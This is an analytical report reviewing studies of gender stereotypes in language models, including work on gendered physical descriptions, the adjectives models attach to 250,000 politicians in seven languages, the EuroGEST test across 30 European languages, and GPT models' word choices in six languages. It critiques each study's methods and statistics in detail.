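Accessibility and fairness researchers often recommend replacing an assumed "she" or "he" with visible details, such as "short hair". Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, tested whether such details are neutral. They collected 316 phrases like "an hourglass figure" or "a chiseled jawline", of which 170 came from language models, 50 from people who described pictures and 96 from novels.

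The researchers asked 304 people in the United States to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person had the feature described in each phrase. Each participant rated a given phrase for only one gender. Participants linked 53 percent of the phrases significantly more strongly with one gender than with the others. They also linked the phrases as a whole more strongly with women than with men, by about a quarter of a point after statistical adjustment.

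That overall difference could mean people expect more talk about women's bodies, which would fit the Congress labels. It could also mean the list contains too many stereotypically feminine phrases, as Wan, Lin and Kreiss acknowledge. The source of the phrases clearly mattered. A strong link with women usually went with a weak link with men among phrases that people had written (a correlation of −0.61), but the two ratings tended to rise together among phrases from novels (0.27).

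The researchers then asked 16 recent language models the same question. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to the human ratings, with an average correlation of 0.67, while OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B reached 0.17. The models generally matched people better on women than on men. They also gave more ratings in the middle of the scale and fewer at the top, so they expressed the associations less strongly than people did.

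Unlike the 2020 tests, this comparison has a human baseline, and it shows no general amplification. But it measures how models respond when asked about a stereotype. A model could give "an hourglass figure" a cautious rating for women and still mention women's figures more often when it writes freely. The participants also rated isolated phrases, and a phrase may seem less gendered in a politician's profile.

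The human ratings are probably the more useful result for image captions. If a system drops "woman" but keeps details about hair and figure, readers may still infer that the person is a woman, and more of the caption may still be about her looks. Wan, Lin and Kreiss also trained a model to predict the human ratings and applied it to 100 works of fiction from before 1923. The physical details of female characters scored higher for women than for men, and those of male characters scored higher for men, even though the model did not rely on the characters' gender.

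## Adjectives for 250,000 politicians in seven languages

Stańczak and colleagues gave language models the names of about 250,000 real politicians, which neither of the 2020 tests did, and collected the words that the models placed next to those names in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. In English, many of the words most typical of women are about looks or marital status. The evidence for the other six languages is more limited, and the study provides little information about how common any of these words are.

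### From a name to a list of words

The researchers took the names from Wikidata, including only politicians with a recorded gender and a birth date before 2001. For English, this left 206,493 men, 44,703 women and 66 people whom they grouped as non-binary, although most are transgender women. The numbers for the other languages are similar or slightly higher, with between four and five men for every woman in each language.

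The researchers put a single blank next to each name and had a model rank the words that could fill it. Stańczak (2023), in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*, reports that the blank comes before the name in Chinese, English, Hindi and Russian, and after it in Arabic, French and Spanish. An English input might be just a blank followed by "Angela Merkel".

The blank holds one item from the model's vocabulary. These models usually split rare words into several pieces, so most rare words can't appear in the results.

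The ranked lists contained every kind of word, so the researchers filtered them. In English they kept the 20 most probable adjectives and the 20 most probable verbs for each name. In the other languages they kept 100 adjectives and 20 verbs, because they expected the English models to have a wider vocabulary. They identified adjectives and verbs using Universal Dependencies, a set of text collections in which every word is labelled with its part of speech. According to an earlier preprint by Stańczak and colleagues, a word counted as an adjective or verb if it was labelled as one anywhere in its language's collections. This rule probably explains why "women", "couple" and "agriculture" appear among the English adjectives. Finally, they reduced each word to its lemma.

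The study covers eight model families, most in more than one size. A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal values adjusted during training.

| Family | Language | Parameters (millions) | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | English | 11 to 223 | Wikipedia, books |
| BERT | English | 110 to 340 | Wikipedia, books |
| BERTweet | English | 110 | Twitter |
| RoBERTa | English | 125 to 355 | Wikipedia, books, news, web pages |
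| XLNet | English | 110 to 340 | Wikipedia, books, news, web pages |
| Multilingual BERT | All seven | 110 | Wikipedia |
| XLM | All seven | 250 to 570 | Wikipedia |
| XLM-RoBERTa | All seven | 125 to 355 | Web pages |

All but XLNet are masked language models, and XLNet can also use the words on both sides of a gap. None of them is a chat model.

The researchers also examined whether the words were positive, negative or neutral. For English they used an existing sentiment lexicon, a list of words with ratings. For each of the other languages they merged several public lists into one, with software that reconciles their different rating scales. They checked the merged lists by using them to label whole texts as positive or negative. The Arabic list scored 82.7 out of 100 and the Spanish list 54.8. The French list scored 72.8, far below the 97.4 of a program trained for that task. Stańczak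 and colleagues expect the lists to do better on single words than on whole texts. This is plausible, but the sentiment results for French and Spanish still deserve some caution.

### How to read the association scores

The study's simpler measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI), the association score from the start of this report. It can take this form:

PMI for women = ln (share of a word's uses that fall beside women's names ÷ share of all words that fall beside women's names)

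The men's score uses the men's shares. If every name has the same number of adjectives, the second share is the share of women among the politicians, which in English is 17.8 percent, compared with 82.2 percent for men.

"Beautiful" scores 1.5 for women and −1.4 for men. Those are the scores of a word with about 80 percent of its uses beside women's names and 20 percent beside men's:

women: ln (0.80 ÷ 0.178) ≈ 1.5

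men: ln (0.20 ÷ 0.822) ≈ −1.4

The distance between the two scores is easier to interpret than either one alone. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, show that it is the logarithm of a ratio, namely how many times likelier the word is beside one group than beside the other. In their own example, from English Wikipedia, the distance for "nurse" is 1.32, so the word is about 3.7 times as likely to occur near words like "she" and "woman" as near words like "he" and "man". For "beautiful" the distance is 2.9, and e^2.9 is about 18. The same calculation works for every word in the English table of Stańczak and colleagues:

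| Word | Score for women | Score for men | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| blonde | 1.7 | −2.2 | 49 times likelier beside women's names |
| divorced | 1.5 | −2.4 | 49 times likelier beside women's names |
| pregnant | 1.4 | −2.5 | 49 times likelier beside women's names |
| fragile | 1.7 | −2.0 | 40 times likelier beside women's names |
| translucent | 1.4 | −2.1 | 33 times likelier beside women's names |
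| lovely | 1.5 | −1.6 | 22 times likelier beside women's names |
| beautiful | 1.5 | −1.4 | 18 times likelier beside women's names |
| capitalist | −3.4 | 0.2 | 37 times likelier beside men's names |
| bolshevik | −3.1 | 0.1 | 25 times likelier beside men's names |

These ratios are approximate. Because of rounding alone, 49 could be anything from 45 to 55. For "divorced" and "pregnant", the shares implied by the two scores also add up to less than 100 percent, perhaps because the table combines several models.

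"Blonde" (1.7) is skewed towards women to a similar degree as "capitalist" (0.2) is skewed towards men. Their scores differ because men make up most of the list, as they do in the Reddit data. A word used only beside women's names would have the maximum score of ln (1 ÷ 0.178), or about 1.73, while the maximum for a word used only beside men's names is ln (1 ÷ 0.822), or about 0.20. "Capitalist" is therefore already at the maximum for men. These limits assume natural logarithms and an equal number of words for each name. Natural logarithms seem to be the right reading, because the shares for "beautiful" would not add up to 100 percent with logarithms to base 2.

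Like an odds ratio, the figure of 18 does not measure how common "beautiful" is, and the published tables give no counts. The formula in the journal version also seems to treat a word ranked twentieth the same as one ranked first, so a word could score highly without ranking first in any model for any politician.

### Adding praise and criticism

PMI cannot tell whether a word praises someone. For that, Stańczak and colleagues use a latent-variable model, a statistical model that they fit to the collected words. It comes from *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling*, the analysis of 3.5 million books, and its central formula is:

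probability of a word, given a gender and a sentiment ∝ exp (baseline for the word + deviation for that gender and sentiment)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The baseline reflects how common the word is in general. The deviation measures how much a particular combination, such as women and positive sentiment, raises the word above that level. A deviation of 0 leaves the word's weight unchanged, a deviation of 1.4 multiplies it by about 4, and a deviation of 3.2 multiplies it by about 25.

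Sentiment is the model's "latent", or hidden, variable. Nobody has labeled each use of "serious" as praise or criticism, so the model infers how a word's uses divide among positive, negative and neutral. A penalty during fitting keeps that division close to the ratings in the sentiment lexicon. A second penalty pulls deviations toward zero unless the data support them, which should reduce the influence of rare words. Without the sentiments and the penalties, the model would rank words in the same order as PMI.

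In the book study, the researchers also ruled out negative deviations, because a negative score for "pregnant" as a critical word could otherwise cancel out a positive score for it as a complimentary one. They report that lifting this rule made little difference. For the politicians, Stańczak and colleagues averaged the results over 40 combinations of penalty strengths and left out the non-binary group because it was too small.

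These are the five English adjectives with the largest deviations in each group, averaged over all the English models:

| Sentiment | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | beautiful (3.2), lovely (3.1), beloved (3.1), sweet (3.1), pregnant (3.1) | bold (1.4), vital (1.4), renowned (1.4), mighty (1.4), modest (1.4) |
| Neutral | bella (3.1), women (3.0), misty (3.0), maternal (3.0), pregnant (3.0) | based (1.2), archeological (1.2), hilly (1.1), variable (1.1), embroider (1.1) |
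| Negative | divorced (3.4), bella (3.2), fragile (3.2), women (3.1), couple (3.0) | stolen (1.5), American (1.4), forbidden (1.4), first (1.4), undergraduate (1.4) |

The women's lists support the claim about appearance words. They also contain words about marriage and motherhood, and a few warmth words, such as "sweet" and, slightly lower, "dear". The positive words for men mostly describe stature and strength of character.

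The sentiment labels are less convincing. The model lists "American", "first" and "great" as negative words for men. It counts "pregnant" as both neutral and positive for women, and "divorced" as both neutral and negative. The preprint also swaps the "positive" and "neutral" column labels, so "beautiful" appears as neutral and "based" as positive. The journal version corrects the swap.

The evidence on competence is mixed. "Educated" is among the ten most typical positive words for women, and none of the men's ten is plainly about ability, although "bold" and "independent" are about drive. The researchers also sorted the 100 most skewed adjectives for each gender by meaning into 13 categories. In some of the models, positive words for men were significantly more often about the mind, such as "intelligent". Negative words for men were more often about feelings, such as "angry", contrary to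 the stereotype of the emotional woman. The book study found neither pattern.

### Results in the other languages

For the seven-language comparison, the researchers used only the three multilingual families. By PMI, "beautiful" and "sweet" are typical words for women in English, French and Chinese, and "attentive" is typical in Russian. Typical words for men include "knowledgeable" and "serious", and in Arabic "prophetic". Because "knowledgeable" describes ability, this is some support for a competence gap, but the researchers don't report in how many languages the word is typical for men.

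The latent-variable model also associates men with "successful" in Arabic and "rich" in Arabic and Russian. Negative words for men include "difficult" in Chinese and Russian, and "serious" in French and Hindi. Typical verbs for men include "sentence" in Chinese and "arrest" in Russian. Stańczak and colleagues say that the positive words for women, unlike the negative ones, are mostly about appearance.

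Spanish is the only one of the six other languages for which the article prints full lists, and they don't fit that summary well. The ten most typical positive words for women are:

- *paciente* (patient), *dulce* (sweet) and *amiga* (friend), which suggest warmth
- *brillante* (brilliant) and *activo* (active), which are closer to competence
- *bonito* (pretty), the only word about looks
- *óptimo* (optimal), *informativo* (informative), *mejor* (better) and *dicho* (said)

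The men's positive list includes *emprendedor* (enterprising), *extraordinario* (extraordinary), *superior* and *excelente* (excellent). *Paciente* and *mejor* appear on both the men's and women's lists, with lower deviations for men. Overall, the Spanish lists link women to warmth more clearly than to looks.

Some of the women's words in Spanish may reflect grammar. *Amiga* (friend), *fundadora* (founder), *protegida* (protected) and *chica* (girl) are all feminine forms. The reduction to lemmas should have turned the first three into *amigo*, *fundador* and *protegido*, but it apparently missed them. A model that has learned Spanish properly will prefer *fundadora* to *fundador* beside a woman's name. Grammar does not explain *dulce* (sweet) as easily, because it has the same form for both genders.

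Stańczak's thesis reports that one version of multilingual BERT produced only 30 different adjectives in Hindi for more than 250,000 names, and that both versions produced only 53 in Chinese. In English, the same two versions produced over 600 for each gender. The researchers kept up to 100 adjectives for each name, so in Hindi and Chinese every politician probably received the same 30 or 53 words, and only the probabilities could differ between women and men. A weak result in either language could therefore reflect a weak test.

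The researchers also grouped words by meaning, using each model's internal representations of them. Every language had a group of words typically linked to women, such as "beautiful". But overall, the groups contained similar proportions of words generated for women and for men. This suggests that the models use much the same vocabulary for both genders, and that the differences come from a fairly small set of words.

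Stańczak and colleagues argue that words typical of men, such as "dead" and "designated", are also common for women, while words typical of women are rare for men. Their evidence is that men's PMI scores are low. But men's scores would tend to be low anyway, because men supply more than four-fifths of the names and so largely determine the baseline. "Capitalist", for example, has a very low PMI score for men but is still about 37 times likelier to appear beside a man's name than a woman's. The imbalance may be real, but these scores are poor evidence for it.

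*Our computers are sexist towards male and female politicians*, a 2021 University of Copenhagen news release, makes the result sound more uniform than it is. It reports that models in all six languages it covers (French is not included) often suggest words about looks and family for women. The journal article lists such words for only some of the languages. The release also gives "militant" as a word for men, but in the article's English table that word scores 0.0 for men and −0.3 for women, so it is only about 1.3 times as likely beside a man's name.

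### Positive and negative words

In English, the adjectives typical of men are more often negative than those typical of women. The researchers took the 100 most skewed adjectives for each gender and estimated what share was negative, with separate effects for the model family, its size and the language. Adding up their published estimates for multilingual BERT gives these shares:

| Language | Negative share, men | Negative share, women |
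|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31% | 33% |
| Chinese | 28% | 27% |
| English | 40% | 30% |
| French | 33% | 39% |
| Hindi | 30% | 35% |
| Russian | 29% | 30% |
| Spanish | 28% | 29% |

English is the exception among the seven languages. In French and Hindi, the share of negative words is five or six percentage points higher for women than for men, and the differences in Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Spanish are small. Positive words make up about 25 percent of women's typical adjectives and 18 percent of men's in English, but 41 and 48 percent in Spanish. In Russian, women's adjectives include more positive words, slightly more negative ones and fewer neutral ones than men's.

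The English result is compatible with a bias against women in office. "Beautiful", "lovely" and "sweet" count as positive, so a model that described women by their looks and men by their politics would appear more positive about women. Stańczak and colleagues suspect that a few strongly positive words, such as "beloved" and "marry", explain much of the difference.

The thesis includes a related test of Czech, Polish and Slovak models, which completed sentences about ordinary men, women and non-binary people. These models also gave men more hurtful completions, mainly because they used more words about violence, death and sickness for men. The test used no names or politicians, but its result is consistent with the words "arrest" and "sentence" from the multilingual models. Men appear more often than women in texts about crime and war, so a model could learn to associate such words with men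 without any judgment about their characters.

### Larger models

The study's most surprising finding was that larger models were not clearly more biased than smaller ones. Earlier research had found that they were. However, the researchers tested whether size changed the proportions of positive, negative and neutral words, not whether larger models use more appearance words for women.

The English estimates for the ALBERT family, calculated in the same way as the figures for the languages, are:

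| Size label | Negative share, men | Negative share, women |
|---|---|---|
| base | 39% | 28% |
| large | 39% | 32% |
| xlarge | 41% | 28% |
| xxlarge | 49% | 30% |

As the model gets larger, the gap between men and women narrows from 11 points to 7, then widens to 13 and almost 20. The trend is not steady, and the study does not test the gap itself for significance. But the gap in the largest version is almost twice that in the smallest, so the table does not show that size is irrelevant. Among the multilingual models, size made almost no difference.

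The size labels are also hard to compare between families. The xxlarge ALBERT has 223 million parameters, fewer than the large BERT, which has 340 million. The method would miss one important kind of growth in bias, because it takes the 100 most skewed words no matter how skewed they are. If "beautiful" were twice as likely beside women's names in a small model and fifty times as likely in a large one, it could be on both lists and would count as one positive word each time.

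Tal, Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?*, measured the strength of the association directly. They gave models a sentence in which a blank "worked as" an occupation, and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" for the blank with American employment statistics. In both families they tested this way, RoBERTa and T5, the larger models followed occupational stereotypes more strongly. The study of politicians also used the two RoBERTa models, so the choice of models cannot fully explain why the conclusions differ. The choice of measure probably matters more.

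Tal and colleagues also used a reading test in which a model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. In one sentence, an engineer tells a client that "she" needs more time to finish a project, and the pronoun means the engineer. Larger models made fewer gender errors, but a larger share of all their errors came from following a stereotype. In the DeBERTa family, that share rose from 17 percent in the smallest model to 41 percent in the largest. A larger model could therefore be more reliable overall but have stronger stereotypes, which show when it makes a mistake.

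These results, like most other evidence on model size, concern jobs and pronouns rather than looks. However, Rowe and colleagues used sentences that also covered personality and appearance, and found that stereotyping increased with size in every model family they tested. The largest model in the study of politicians has 570 million parameters, while GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, so that study's finding gives little guidance about models of GPT-3's size or larger.

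Model families differed more clearly than model sizes. XLNet used more negative words than ALBERT for both genders, by about 11 percentage points for men and 9 for women, while RoBERTa used 9 points fewer for men. The families differ in both design and training text, so the study cannot show which caused the gap. Isabelle Augenstein, one of the researchers, suggests in the University of Copenhagen's release that developers could train models on better sources, such as text from Denmark's public broadcaster. That might reduce insults, but it would probably have less effect on appearance words, since journalists also write more about the looks of women in politics.

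### Testing the result

Several of the most typical words for women, such as "translucent", have no obvious connection with women or politics. "Ambiguous" and "irrelevant" also score about 1.5. Of the 13 adjectives that lean most toward women by PMI, three are about looks ("blonde", "beautiful" and "lovely") and three are about marriage or pregnancy. Most of the others look like noise, apart from "fragile" and "feminine". The six words about looks, marriage or pregnancy are still hard to dismiss as chance, because the men's words include nothing comparable.

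Some of the noise may come from first names. "Bella" means "beautiful" in Italian and Spanish, but it is also a woman's name, as with the American congresswoman Bella Abzug. "Misty" and "stormy", which also lean strongly toward women, are first names too. In English the blank comes directly before a person's name, where a first name fits naturally, so with these words a model may have been adding to the name rather than describing anyone. This does not explain "beautiful" or "divorced".

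Rare words are another source of noise, because PMI tends to exaggerate them. Valentini and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty:

95 percent interval = distance between the scores ± 1.96 × √(1 ÷ uses beside women + 1 ÷ uses beside men)

In the English data, a hypothetical word with 400 uses beside women's names and 100 beside men's would have a ratio of about 18, the same as "beautiful", with an interval from 15 to 23. With four uses beside women's names and one beside a man's, the ratio would still be 18, but the interval would run from 2 to about 165. The tables for politicians include neither counts nor intervals, so a reader cannot tell which case "translucent" or "blonde" resembles. The formula probably understates the uncertainty because it treats every use as independent, even though many politicians share a first name and several of the models learned from the same text.

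A more basic difficulty is that the models may be responding only to first names. Most of the 250,000 politicians are obscure, and a Wikipedia article in any one of the seven languages was enough for inclusion. A model that has learned almost nothing about a local councillor called Maria can still tell that Maria is usually a woman's name, and may then offer words it associates with women in general. Books link "beautiful", "lovely" and "sweet" to women of every kind, so the results could look much the same for a list of nurses or accountants. The researchers could have tested this by running the same procedure on ordinary people's names. Without that comparison, the study shows that the models associate appearance words with the names of women politicians, but not that they learned to describe these politicians by their looks.

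The researchers also did not match women and men by office, party or country, so the distinctive words for men may partly reflect who the men are. "Bolshevik" fits a Soviet politician born in 1900, and the list probably includes more men than women from that generation. Differences in office could also explain some political words, but they are less likely to explain "blonde".

The thesis describes three additional analyses that come closest to such controls. One covered the 10,000 politicians whom Wikipedia mentions most often in each language, and another covered politicians from countries where the language has official status. The third compared politicians born before and after January 1, 1946. None showed a clear pattern, except that English words were somewhat more negative about politicians from English-speaking countries. But all three measured only negative sentiment, so they don't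 show whether "beautiful" is as typical of a famous prime minister as of an unknown deputy. That comparison would separate what a model has learned about a person from what it associates with her first name.

The study also has no human baseline, and the Reddit comments that some of the same researchers analyzed cannot serve as one, so it is unclear whether the models exaggerated an existing difference.

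### Newer models

No one seems to have repeated this study with recent models. A researcher could ask a chat model for 20 adjectives about each politician and count them in the same way, but its answers might be too polite to show some of the associations that appear when a model fills in a blank.

*Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a newer test involving real politicians, reversed the task by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, guess the gender of members of the European Parliament from what they said. The researchers read 200 wrong guesses in which the model had expressed the highest confidence. The model had often taken an assertive, formal or analytical tone as a sign of a man, and a focus on social or environmental issues as a sign of a woman. It was also more likely to label far-left members as women and conservative members as men, and it misclassified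 several older women because they spoke formally.

These explanations resemble the link between men and competence words in the older models. But they come only from wrong guesses, where stereotypes are likely to be most visible, and they don't show how often the model relied on the same cues when it guessed correctly. They also concern how politicians speak, so GPT-4o could link an analytical speech to a man and still call a particular congresswoman analytical when asked to describe her.

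## Stereotypes of looks and warmth across European and Asian languages

The study of 250,000 politicians found clear appearance words for women in English but weaker evidence in its other six languages. Two later projects test for stereotypes of looks and warmth in many more languages, including Finnish, Polish and Korean. EuroGEST, the forced-choice test by Rowe and colleagues, covers 30 European languages. In *Gender Bias in Large Language Models across Multiple Languages*, Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's models in English, French, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Both projects use prompts about unnamed speakers or invented people, not public figures, so the results show what models associate with women and men in general.

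### Where languages show gender

A test that works in one language may be impossible in another, because languages mark a person's gender in different places. Rowe and colleagues group their 30 languages roughly like this:

| Words that can show gender | Languages |
|---|---|
| None | Estonian, Finnish, Hungarian, Turkish |
| Pronouns only | Danish, Dutch, English, Irish, Norwegian, Swedish |
| Nouns and usually adjectives, but not verbs | French, Galician, German, Greek, Portuguese, Romanian, Spanish |
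| Nouns, adjectives and verbs | Bulgarian, Catalan, Croatian, Czech, Italian, Latvian, Lithuanian, Maltese, Polish, Russian, Slovak, Slovenian, Ukrainian |

"I am emotional" doesn't indicate the speaker's gender in English, but a Slovak speaker has to choose between "emotívny" (masculine) and "emotívna" (feminine). Researchers can use this choice to test which gender a model associates with a trait. But if they give a model an adjective and ask whether it describes a man or a woman, the ending indicates the answer. Reducing words to lemmas, as in the politician study, removes the endings from a model's answers but can't remove them from a question.

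Grammar may also influence which adjectives a model chooses. In *What an Elegant Bridge*, Mihaylov and Shtedritski (2024) had Mistral-7B, a small open model, describe ordinary nouns in ten languages with grammatical gender. "Bridge", for example, is masculine in Spanish and feminine in German. They translated the adjectives into English, which removed the gender endings, and trained a program to guess each noun's gender from them. The program was right 62 percent of the time on average. In Spanish, "brave" was associated more with masculine nouns and "desolate" with feminine ones.

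The effect is modest, and similar experiments with human speakers have often failed to replicate. Still, *ministra*, the Spanish word for a woman minister, is grammatically feminine, so counting the adjectives around it can't separate the influence of the noun's gender from that of the minister's.

### How EuroGEST builds its sentences

Rowe and colleagues started from GEST, a set of 3,565 English sentences that another team wrote after consulting gender experts. Each sentence is in the first person and fits one of 16 stereotypes:

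- Women are emotional and irrational; gentle, kind and submissive; empathetic and caring; neat and diligent; social; weak; beautiful.
- Men are tough and rough; self-confident; professional; rational; providers; leaders; childish; sexual; strong.

The researchers used Google Translate to translate the sentences into 29 languages. In languages such as Dutch and Finnish, where the sentences don't reveal the speaker's gender, one translation was enough. For the 20 languages in the lower two rows of the table, they attributed each sentence first to a man and then to a woman, translated both versions and extracted the quotation. "I gave up easily without a fight" has two forms in Italian, with "arreso" for a man and "arresa" for a woman, so it became a gendered pair. "I started my own company when I was 18" is the same for both, so it became a neutral sentence. If the two versions differed by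 more than two letters in one word, the researchers discarded them.

A neutral sentence needs a frame, such as "he said" or "she said" after the quotation, to create a choice between a male and a female speaker. Seven languages, including Spanish and Finnish, don't distinguish "he said" from "she said" in this construction, so the frame in those languages is "the man said" or "the woman said".

The final set contains 14,538 gendered pairs and 56,497 neutral sentences. Software also removed doubtful translations, and the losses were uneven. Only 43 of the 243 sentences about beauty remained in Maltese, compared with 221 in Finnish. Slavic languages lost many sentences because they often mark gender on several words. Any comparison between two languages is therefore partly a comparison of different sentences.

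Professional translators checked 100 sentences in each language, gave the translations an average score of 90.8 out of 100, and agreed with 95.9 percent of the gender labels. The published frames for Russian and Ukrainian mistakenly combine "she" with a masculine verb, as in the Russian "сказал она" instead of "сказала она". If the test used these frames, the feminine versions would have seemed less probable for every stereotype. Comparing the stereotypes with one another should remove most of that distortion.

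### From probabilities to scores

Rowe and colleagues take the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) and average these logarithms over the sentence. If M is the average for the masculine version and F the average for the feminine one, then:

masculine score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(F − M))

A score of 0.5 means that the model finds the two versions equally likely, and a higher score means that it favors the masculine one. (The published formula has M and F the wrong way round, but the description around it makes the intended meaning clear.)

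Averaging over the whole sentence makes strong preferences look small. Suppose two versions of a ten-token sentence differ only in "he" and "she", and "he" is four times as probable. The difference between M and F is then ln 4 ÷ 10, or about 0.14, and the score is only 0.53. Scores also tend to be closer to 0.5 in languages whose words break into more tokens.

The researchers average the scores of all the sentences for each stereotype. Because the models generally prefer masculine forms, they use seven female and seven male stereotypes to estimate each model's usual masculine score in each language, then measure how far each stereotype's score is from it. In their example, the usual score is 0.60 and the score for "women are neat" is 0.45, so those sentences lean feminine by 0.15.

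They also rank the 16 stereotypes from most masculine to most feminine and calculate an overall stereotype rate, which is the average score for the male stereotypes divided by the average for the female ones. A rate of 1 means no stereotyping.

### The strongest stereotypes and the exceptions

The researchers tested 24 open models from six families. EuroLLM, Salamandra and Teuken come from projects that focus on European languages, while Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Aya Expanse are general multilingual families from Alibaba, Meta and Cohere. The models have 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, which makes them much smaller than GPT-3.

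Thirteen of the 16 stereotypes appeared consistently across the models and languages. The strongest stereotypes of women were that they are beautiful, empathetic and neat, and the strongest of men were that they are leaders, strong, tough and professional. This is much broader evidence for a link between women and looks than the politician study offers. Among the warmth stereotypes, the result is clearest for empathy, since "gentle, kind and submissive" and "social" were not among the strongest. Most of the strongest male stereotypes concern agency rather than ability, though "professional" covers some of both.

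The three exceptions were "women are weak", "men are providers" and "men are sexual", which were neutral or reversed in most languages. The "men are sexual" sentences more often went with feminine forms, which Rowe and colleagues think reflects the sexualization of women in text. If they are right, this is another link between women and the body, even though the test's designers classed the sentences as stereotypes about men.

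To compare languages, the researchers ranked the stereotypes in the official languages of the European Union, using one mid-sized model each from EuroLLM, Salamandra and Teuken. Some languages stood out in all three models:

- In Slovenian, "women are weak" leaned clearly feminine.
- In Czech, "men are childish" leaned feminine instead of masculine.
- In Croatian, "men are professional" ranked as especially masculine.

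Other unusual results appeared in only one model. "Women are emotional" was the most feminine stereotype in Polish for Salamandra, and "men are strong" ranked unusually low for masculinity in Slovak for EuroLLM. A result that recurs in three models is less likely to come from one developer's training, but it could still come from the translated sentences, which were the same for all three.

The first-person wording also limits what the beauty result can show. A low masculine score for sentences about beauty means that the model assigns a higher probability to a female speaker. This may be because women in the training text talk about their own looks more than men do, or because other people write more about women's looks. A profile of a female minister is written in the third person, so only the second explanation would bear directly on how others describe her.

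### Size, language skills and chat training

The clearest evidence on model size comes from five Qwen models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Every stereotype except the three weak ones grew stronger as the models got larger. Rowe and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at learning complex patterns in text, including gender stereotypes.

The same explanation could account for differences between model families and between languages. EuroLLM, Salamandra, Teuken and Aya had higher average stereotype rates than Qwen and Llama, which support fewer of the 30 languages. Models also generally had higher rates in languages they officially support. A low rate may therefore mean only that a model performs poorly in a language, and stereotyping could increase as its performance improves.

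Instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow requests, did not consistently reduce the stereotypes, and some tuned models had higher rates than their base versions. However, developers tune models to write better replies, while EuroGEST measures the probability of prewritten sentences. A tuned model could still associate beauty with women but avoid mentioning looks when a user asks about a senator.

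### Choosing from 108 words

Ding and colleagues come closer to an actual description, because they had models choose words for a person. They first had ChatGPT list words that suit people in various occupations, then sorted the words into five categories. The article gives the total as 108, although the published English list has 99 entries:

| Category | Meaning | Examples | English entries |
|---|---|---|---|
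| Outlook | Looks and style | cute, elegant, photogenic | 9 |
| Communal | Mostly warmth | caring, friendly, patient | 24 |
| Standout | Mostly ability | intelligent, skilled, knowledgeable | 21 |
| Personal quality | Drive and character | ambitious, confident, reliable | 32 |
| Imaginative | Creativity | creative, curious, artistic | 13 |

The categories are not entirely clean. "Meticulous" counts as communal, for example, although it describes careful work rather than kindness.

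The models then had to pick ten words from the list for someone like Ashley, a 20-year-old female doctor, or Joseph, a male doctor of the same age. Four names, three ages, 50 occupations and two genders gave 1,200 prompts per language. The preprint by Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2024), under the same title, had used only 360. The researchers gave these prompts to GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 and compared the answers using a disparity score:

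disparity = share of women's descriptions with the word ÷ share of men's descriptions with the word

A disparity above 1 means the word is more common in descriptions of women. For rare words, the disparity is close to an odds ratio. In the earlier invented example, where "elegant" appears in 40 of 1,000 descriptions of women and 10 of 1,000 of men, the disparity is 4.0 and the odds ratio is 4.1.

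The models used warmth words more often for women than for men in all six languages. The difference was slight for ChatGPT and GPT-4 in Japanese and much larger in the other languages. Every model used words for drive and character more often for men in every language. The models also used ability words more often for men, although the gap was small for GPT-3 in Spanish, ChatGPT in French and GPT-4 in Japanese.

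The results for looks are the least informative. In some languages, GPT-3 picked too few appearance words for the researchers to report a score. For the other two models, they published bar charts that stop at 2, so a disparity of 2 would look the same as one of 10. The accompanying text does not discuss the appearance scores.

Differences between languages could also come from the translated word lists rather than from the models. The French list has "polie" for "polished", but "polie" usually means "polite" when it describes a woman, so a word about manners counts as one about looks. It also has "ténébreuse", which means dark or brooding, for "tenacious". The Chinese list includes words for "pretty" and "good-looking" that the English list lacks.

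The French and Spanish lists also contain both the masculine and feminine forms of many adjectives, such as "élégant" and "élégante". The published formula treats each form as a separate adjective. Unless the researchers combined the two forms, "élégante" would count as a women's word because of its ending.

### Choosing "he" or "she"

Ding and colleagues also reversed the task by having ChatGPT put "he" or "she" into a sentence about the most elegant, or most intelligent, person someone had ever seen. They left out French and Spanish because the adjective would reveal the person's gender, and they left out Korean without explaining why.

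In English, Chinese and Japanese, appearance words led strongly to "she", while words about ability and drive led to "he". Warmth words barely favored either pronoun, which seems to contradict the first test, where women received more of them. A general preference for "he" could explain both results. If a model chooses "he" twice as often when the adjective gives no clue to gender, and a warmth word is twice as likely in descriptions of women, the two effects cancel out. Rowe and colleagues adjust for this preference, but Ding and colleagues do not.

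### Looks as a topic of conversation

The largest differences between languages appeared when the researchers had GPT-4 write two-line dialogues. Graduate students labeled the topic of each one. The table gives the share of dialogues about appearance and about careers or personal development:

| Language | Appearance, two women | Appearance, two men | Career, two women | Career, two men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
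| English | 8% | 0% | 42% | 56% |
| French | 8% | 0% | 22% | 32% |
| Spanish | 6% | 2% | 24% | 36% |
| Chinese | 46% | 2% | 22% | 58% |
| Japanese | 52% | 0% | 22% | 48% |
| Korean | 40% | 0% | 12% | 16% |

Appearance almost never came up in dialogues between a woman and a man. In one English example from the appearance category, a woman asks a friend whether a dress suits her. Ding and colleagues see the much higher figures in the three Asian languages as a sign that the bias is regional.

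That conclusion seems too broad, because ChatGPT's results don't split clearly between European and Asian languages. In figures from Zhao and colleagues, appearance made up 56 percent of ChatGPT's dialogues between women in Chinese, but 22 percent in French, 17 percent in Korean and 14 percent in Japanese. The preprint used models instead of students to label the topics, but this probably doesn't explain the pattern, since its GPT-4 figures are within a few points of the later ones.

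The samples are also small. The researchers report 100 dialogues for each pairing, but every percentage in the GPT-4 results is even, which suggests they may have labeled only 50. In that case, the English figure of 8 percent would represent four dialogues. The gap between English and Japanese is too large to be due to chance, but the differences among the European languages could be.

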